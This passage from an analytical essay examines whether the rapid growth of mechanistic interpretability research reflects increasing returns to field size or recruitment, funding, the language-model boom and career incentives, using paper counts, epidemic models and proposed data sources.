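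The field's total growth is, by definition, ICML's growth multiplied by the field's growth relative to ICML, so that split is exact. The effects of money, open weights and careers need not multiply to the total in this way, so we can't continue the split by dividing by a factor for each.

A single paper can depend on all four explanations. For example, a student might have started a doctorate in 2023 because ChatGPT made her curious, received her stipend from a grant, learned the methods from ARENA's tutorials, and published a paper on Llama in 2025. If the boom, the grant, the open weights or the course had been missing, she might never have written the paper, so each explanation could account for all of it.

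Suppose a field publishes 100 papers in a year, and that none of them would exist without open weights and 30 would exist without grants. Someone studying open weights would credit them with all 100 papers, and someone studying grants would credit grants with 70, so the two credits add up to 170 papers when only 100 were published. Taking logarithms would separate the two causes cleanly only if each multiplied output by the same amount whether or not the other was present, but grants for studying a model's internals help far less when researchers have no model to open.

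Some of the causes are partly effects of the field's own size. Funders gave more after they had seen results, and graduates of the training programmes became mentors. Deducting all the grants as an outside cause would therefore remove some of the field's effect on its own growth, while deducting none would credit the field with money that would have come anyway.

Not all feedback raises output per researcher. For example, a bigger field has its own workshop, which raises the field's paper count by collecting papers that researchers would otherwise have sent elsewhere or left on a forum.

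### A low and a high estimate

Since the causes overlap, the unexplained remainder can only be a range. Both estimates below cover two years of growth.

| Estimate | Growth | Divided by | Unexplained remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7.7 (conference papers, 2023 to 2025) | 1.6 for growth in all papers | 4.7 |
| Low | 5.6 (workshop submissions, 2024 to 2026) | 2.6 for ICML's growth, 1.55 for the shift to language models, 1.2 for solo papers | 1.16 |

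The high estimate adjusts only for the growth of machine learning. It assumes that language models drew nobody into the field, that no paper was older research under a new name, and that no work moved from forums to conferences. All three assumptions are false, so 4.7 is an upper bound.

The low estimate assumes that the field's share should have risen as fast as that of language-model papers, which went from about 12% to 19% of the main conferences' papers between 2024 and 2025. It also treats the whole rise in solo authorship as spurious and peculiar to the workshop. This is the double subtraction described above, done deliberately to get a floor. The remaining growth, a factor of 1.16, amounts to about 110 of the 801 papers. The organisers' decision to accept papers already in the ICML programme, or late arrivals who had been working on the subject in 2024, could account for that many,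 so the low estimate is not distinguishable from zero.

A middle estimate seems the most believable, with growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 over two years left to explain. Workshop submissions grew by a factor of 2.15 after adjusting for the growth in ICML submissions, and conference papers grew by a factor of about 2.0 after adjusting for the growth in language-model papers. These figures are close partly by luck, because the two adjustments remove different things. Also adjusting the workshop figure for the shift to language models lowers it to 1.4.

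Increasing returns can't directly explain even all of that growth. In the formula Y = A × N^b, with A held constant, each doubling of people brings b doublings of papers. One of those doublings comes from having twice as many people, and the other b − 1 come from higher output per person. Increasing returns therefore directly account for (b − 1)/b of any growth in output. The table applies this to the workshop's 5.6-fold growth.

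| Value of b | Where the value comes from | Growth in people needed | Rise in papers per person | Direct share of increasing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | Highest figure in comparisons between subfields | 5.0 times | 1.12 times | 7% |
| 1.20 | Illustration | 4.2 times | 1.33 times | 17% |
| 1.37 | Highest figure for a single growing field (quantum computing) | 3.5 times | 1.59 times | 27% |

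Even at the highest value, nearly three-quarters of the growth must come from more people. If the number of researchers had grown only 2.6-fold, as ICML submissions did, b would have to be 1.8 to produce 801 papers, far above any value that Bettencourt or Dong and their colleagues measured. Increasing returns can therefore explain most of the growth only if higher productivity also brought in the new people.

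### Growth without rising productivity

Recruitment alone can produce very fast growth, so the field's fast growth is not by itself good evidence of increasing returns.

In a simple model, 1,000 people might take up a subject and ten already have. Each researcher recruits about one newcomer a year at first, then fewer as fewer people remain outside the field. Nobody leaves, and each researcher writes one paper a year.

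| | Start | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 10 | 39 | 149 | 474 | 924 |
| Papers | 10 | 39 | 149 | 474 | 924 |
| Growth over two years | | 3.9 times | 3.8 times | 3.2 times | 1.9 times |

The result is an S-shaped curve. Somebody who saw only the first six years would see the field grow 47-fold, though output per person never changed.

The epidemic model of Bettencourt and colleagues is a more realistic version, with four groups of people. S is the people who could take up the idea, E those who have met it but not yet published on it, I those who are publishing on it, and R those who have stopped. With P for all four groups together, the model is

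dS/dt = ΛP − βSI/P

dE/dt = βSI/P − κE

dI/dt = κE − γI

dR/dt = γI

The pool S grows at the rate Λ (for three of the fields, by a fixed number of people a year), and contact with active researchers moves people from S to E at a rate set by β. The average apprenticeship lasts 1/κ years, and a researcher stays active for 1/γ years. The modelers also tried a term for repeated contact between apprentices and active researchers, but found they could describe the data well without it. The equations don't include output per person.

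Apprenticeships lasted an estimated 1.4 to 5 years, and active periods ranged from about six months for cosmic strings to ten years for carbon nanotubes. While active, a researcher passed the idea on to between about two and 64 others, mostly because people stay active for years rather than because they make many contacts at once.

The model gives only the number of authors. The table shows the pattern of growth in that number alongside each field's exponent, which plays the same role as b.

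| Field | Exponent | How the number of authors grew |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing | 1.37 (1.00 in its early years) | Slowly for over twenty years, then fast |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.32 | Fast |
| Cosmological inflation (the early expansion of the universe) | 1.28 | Almost in a straight line for over twenty years |
| Cosmic strings | 1.13 | In an S-curve, with fewer new authors towards the end |
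| H5N1 bird flu | 0.87 | Fast, with no sign of levelling off |
| Prions | 0.78 | In an S-curve, perhaps levelling off |

The exponent doesn't reliably predict the shape of a field's growth curve. Inflation research had clearly increasing returns by this measure but never went through an exponential phase. Bettencourt and colleagues suggest that recruitment is "the fundamental driver of scientific development" and that productivity follows a stable rule in each field as it grows.

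Quantum computing's exponent was 1.00 until about 1,000 new authors a year were arriving, and 1.37 after that. Mechanistic interpretability, with a couple of hundred full-time researchers, may well still have an exponent of 1.00, though this is only one precedent. Research on carbon nanotubes began with about 500 people already in the E group, because scientists who worked on similar forms of carbon were ready to switch. NLP researchers who had already probed BERT were in much the same position when mechanistic interpretability reached language models, and a field with such a reserve can grow very quickly at first.

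The model's good fit is limited evidence that it is right, because each field gets its own starting numbers and rates, and for quantum computing the researchers had to set the pool to start growing in 1990. They say that models with longer apprenticeships or changing contact rates might fit equally well. The model shows that a field can grow this way without increasing returns, which weakens the inference from growth to productivity, but it doesn't show that mechanistic interpretability did.

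Fast growth isn't rare among topics in AI either. Of the 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022 in Khanbayov and Kurban's data, 30 had at least tripled by 2025. In the five historical cases they studied, including transformers and diffusion models, the surge came one to three years after a topic first appeared at scale. Mechanistic interpretability took two years to grow from 13 papers to 100, which is ordinary by that standard.

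### The sparse autoencoder test

Sparse autoencoders gave good results in 2023, and by mid-2024 researchers could use them to extract features from models with billions of weights, according to Barez and colleagues. In March 2025, Nanda's team reported disappointing results for the method. Each explanation of the field's growth implies something different about what should have happened next.

| Explanation | What one would expect after March 2025 |
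|---|---|
| Increasing returns, with people joining because the work pays off | Entry slows, after a delay |
| Recruitment by contact | Growth continues, since more researchers are there to recruit |
| Doable projects and credentials | Growth continues, and newcomers change method |
| Language-model boom and AI writing tools | The workshop rises with ICML, whatever happens to any one method |
| Philanthropic money | Growth slows once funders' cooler priorities reach their grants |

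The workshop kept growing, but whether its growth slowed relative to ICML's can't be determined from the raw figures without a monthly baseline. Workshop submissions rose 2.2-fold up to August 2025 and 2.5-fold afterwards, but ICML's growth was accelerating too. The workshop's August deadline fell about seven months into the year in which ICML's submissions doubled. If nearly all of ICML's surge came after August, the workshop outgrew ICML by a factor of 1.75 before the deadline and 1.23 after it, so the field's lead grew more slowly once the disappointing news was out. If the surge was spread evenly through the year, the factors are 1.16 and 1.86, so the lead grew faster after the news.

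The rising half of the wave fits increasing returns better. A new shared method arrived, and conference papers on the field rose from 27 to 100. But the method also gave students a standard project, so the rise fits the career explanation too. Papers on flow matching increased slightly faster that year without the method.

An older case suggests that bad news affects a field slowly. In the 1980s and 1990s, cosmic strings and inflation were rival explanations of the large-scale structure of the universe, and about 15% of the authors in either field had also published on the other. Precise measurements of the cosmic microwave background then favoured inflation. Fewer new authors took up cosmic strings and more took up inflation, but Bettencourt and colleagues still described cosmic strings as expanding fast, with hundreds of new papers and authors every year. If mechanistic interpretability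 behaves similarly, we would expect researchers to move gradually from sparse autoencoders to other methods while the field as a whole keeps growing.

The test may also have come too early. If the shortest apprenticeship in the six fields, 1.4 years, applies here, most newcomers who submitted in spring 2026 had started by about the end of 2024, before DeepMind's report. Newcomers who took Nanda's three-month route into research, however, would have had time to react to the report. The edition after 2026 should be more informative, because by then both groups will have had the chance to go elsewhere.

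Some people may have discounted the bad news because the field was large. In a forum thread about unfavourable findings on sparse autoencoders, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a self-described outsider guessed that the method made up half of mechanistic interpretability and thought it unlikely that so many talented people were mistaken. One comment is weak evidence, and nobody seems to have measured the method's share of the field. But if many newcomers reason like this, a field's size can attract people even when its results disappoint.

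### What entry counts can't show

An advocate of increasing returns can fairly reply that the claim is about output per researcher, while every test above measures how many people or papers arrived. Even if outside causes brought in every newcomer, each could still have made other researchers more productive through shared tools and criticism, which would keep b above 1, so counting entrants can't refute the claim.

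The reply is correct, but if entry counts can't refute increasing returns, they can't support them either, so the field's rapid growth is no longer evidence for the claim. An advocate then needs figures for output per person, and the available ones are too poor to use. Insiders' impressions imply that the field grew about 2.1-fold a year. Combining that rate with the paper counts gives these values of b.

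| Output | Growth in papers | Growth in people | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers, 2023 to 2024 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.99 |
| Conference papers, 2024 to 2025 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.77 |
| Workshop submissions, 2024 to 2025, counted as one year | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.09 |
| Workshop submissions, 2024 to 2025, counted as the actual 15 months | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.87 |

This table can support opposite conclusions. Counting the gap between two workshops as 15 months instead of a year turns increasing returns into decreasing ones. The value of 1.77 is implausible, and probably reflects authors who started sending to main conferences the kind of work they had previously sent to workshops.

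Papers are also a doubtful measure of output. Barez and colleagues say that researchers still disagree about how to define a successful result and often validate methods by whether an explanation seems plausible, rather than by rigorous tests. The paper calls evaluation methods and safety benchmarks the field's most pressing open problems. Until researchers agree on a measure of success, a high exponent can't show that they are learning more per person.

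Even the right value of N is unclear, because researchers can help one another only if their work has something in common. Barez and colleagues sort current research into six orientations, from complete reverse engineering to methods in which models explain themselves. If b is 1.2 and the field consists of six equal groups that share nothing, total output would be about 30% lower than for one united field of the same size, because each group gets the returns of a field one-sixth as large. The groups do share models, software and many techniques, so the loss should be smaller. But if the field is dividing as it grows, it loses some of the gain from its size.

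### Data that would decide the question

The most useful data would be a yearly list of people and papers from the same source, so that N and Y refer to the same population. Arditi and colleagues point out that ICLR publishes all its submissions with their authors' names, including rejected and withdrawn ones. Anyone could select the mechanistic interpretability papers by method, count the distinct authors each year, divide the credit for each paper among its authors, and estimate b. Doing the same for video generation, flow matching and AI control would show whether the result is specific to this field. If b were 1.2 in all four fields, AI tools or a change in publishing habits would be the more likely cause.

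Even a good estimate of b would mix the effect of field size with the effect of newcomers who differ from the pioneers. Tracking the pioneers' output over time would help separate the two. If the people who were active in 2022 produce more as the field grows, after adjusting for seniority and AI assistance, they may be benefiting from the newcomers. If their output falls because they spend time on supervision, and the newcomers eventually match them, the gain is postponed or absent. It would be better still to find places where the number of newcomers jumped for an unrelated reason, such as a university that happened to win a large grant, and check whether the researchers already there became more productive than their counterparts elsewhere.

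A fixed task would measure the quality of output better than papers do. The forum essay *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* argues that a research approach without a clear argument for its eventual usefulness should be useful for some task now and get better at it over time. Contests in which teams look for a goal hidden in a model could provide such a task. Organisers could record how many hours a team needs to find the goal, and repeat the contest every year with models of similar difficulty. To exclude the effect of better AI assistants, they could give two teams the same assistant, let one use only the interpretability methods of 2023 and the other use newer methods too, and compare their times. The difference would measure progress in the methods, and dividing it by the number of researchers would come much closer to measuring increasing returns.

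Co-authorship records would test one mechanism for increasing returns, that collaboration makes researchers more productive. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* compares the birth of a field to percolation, the point at which scattered patches join into one connected whole. After that point, a chain of co-authors links nearly every active researcher to nearly every other. If collaboration has this effect, output per person should rise around the time the field's separate groups join up, and not before. If output per person rose throughout machine learning in the same year, the network contributed little to the rise.

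Bettencourt and colleagues suggest using thesis records to tell whether a field grew because new people entered the pool of potential researchers or because contact converted people already in it. For mechanistic interpretability, one could check what each author of a 2025 paper in the field had published before 2022. Finding many former BERT researchers would support relabelling, while finding many people with no earlier papers would support recruitment. Neither result would show whether those people became more productive after joining the field.
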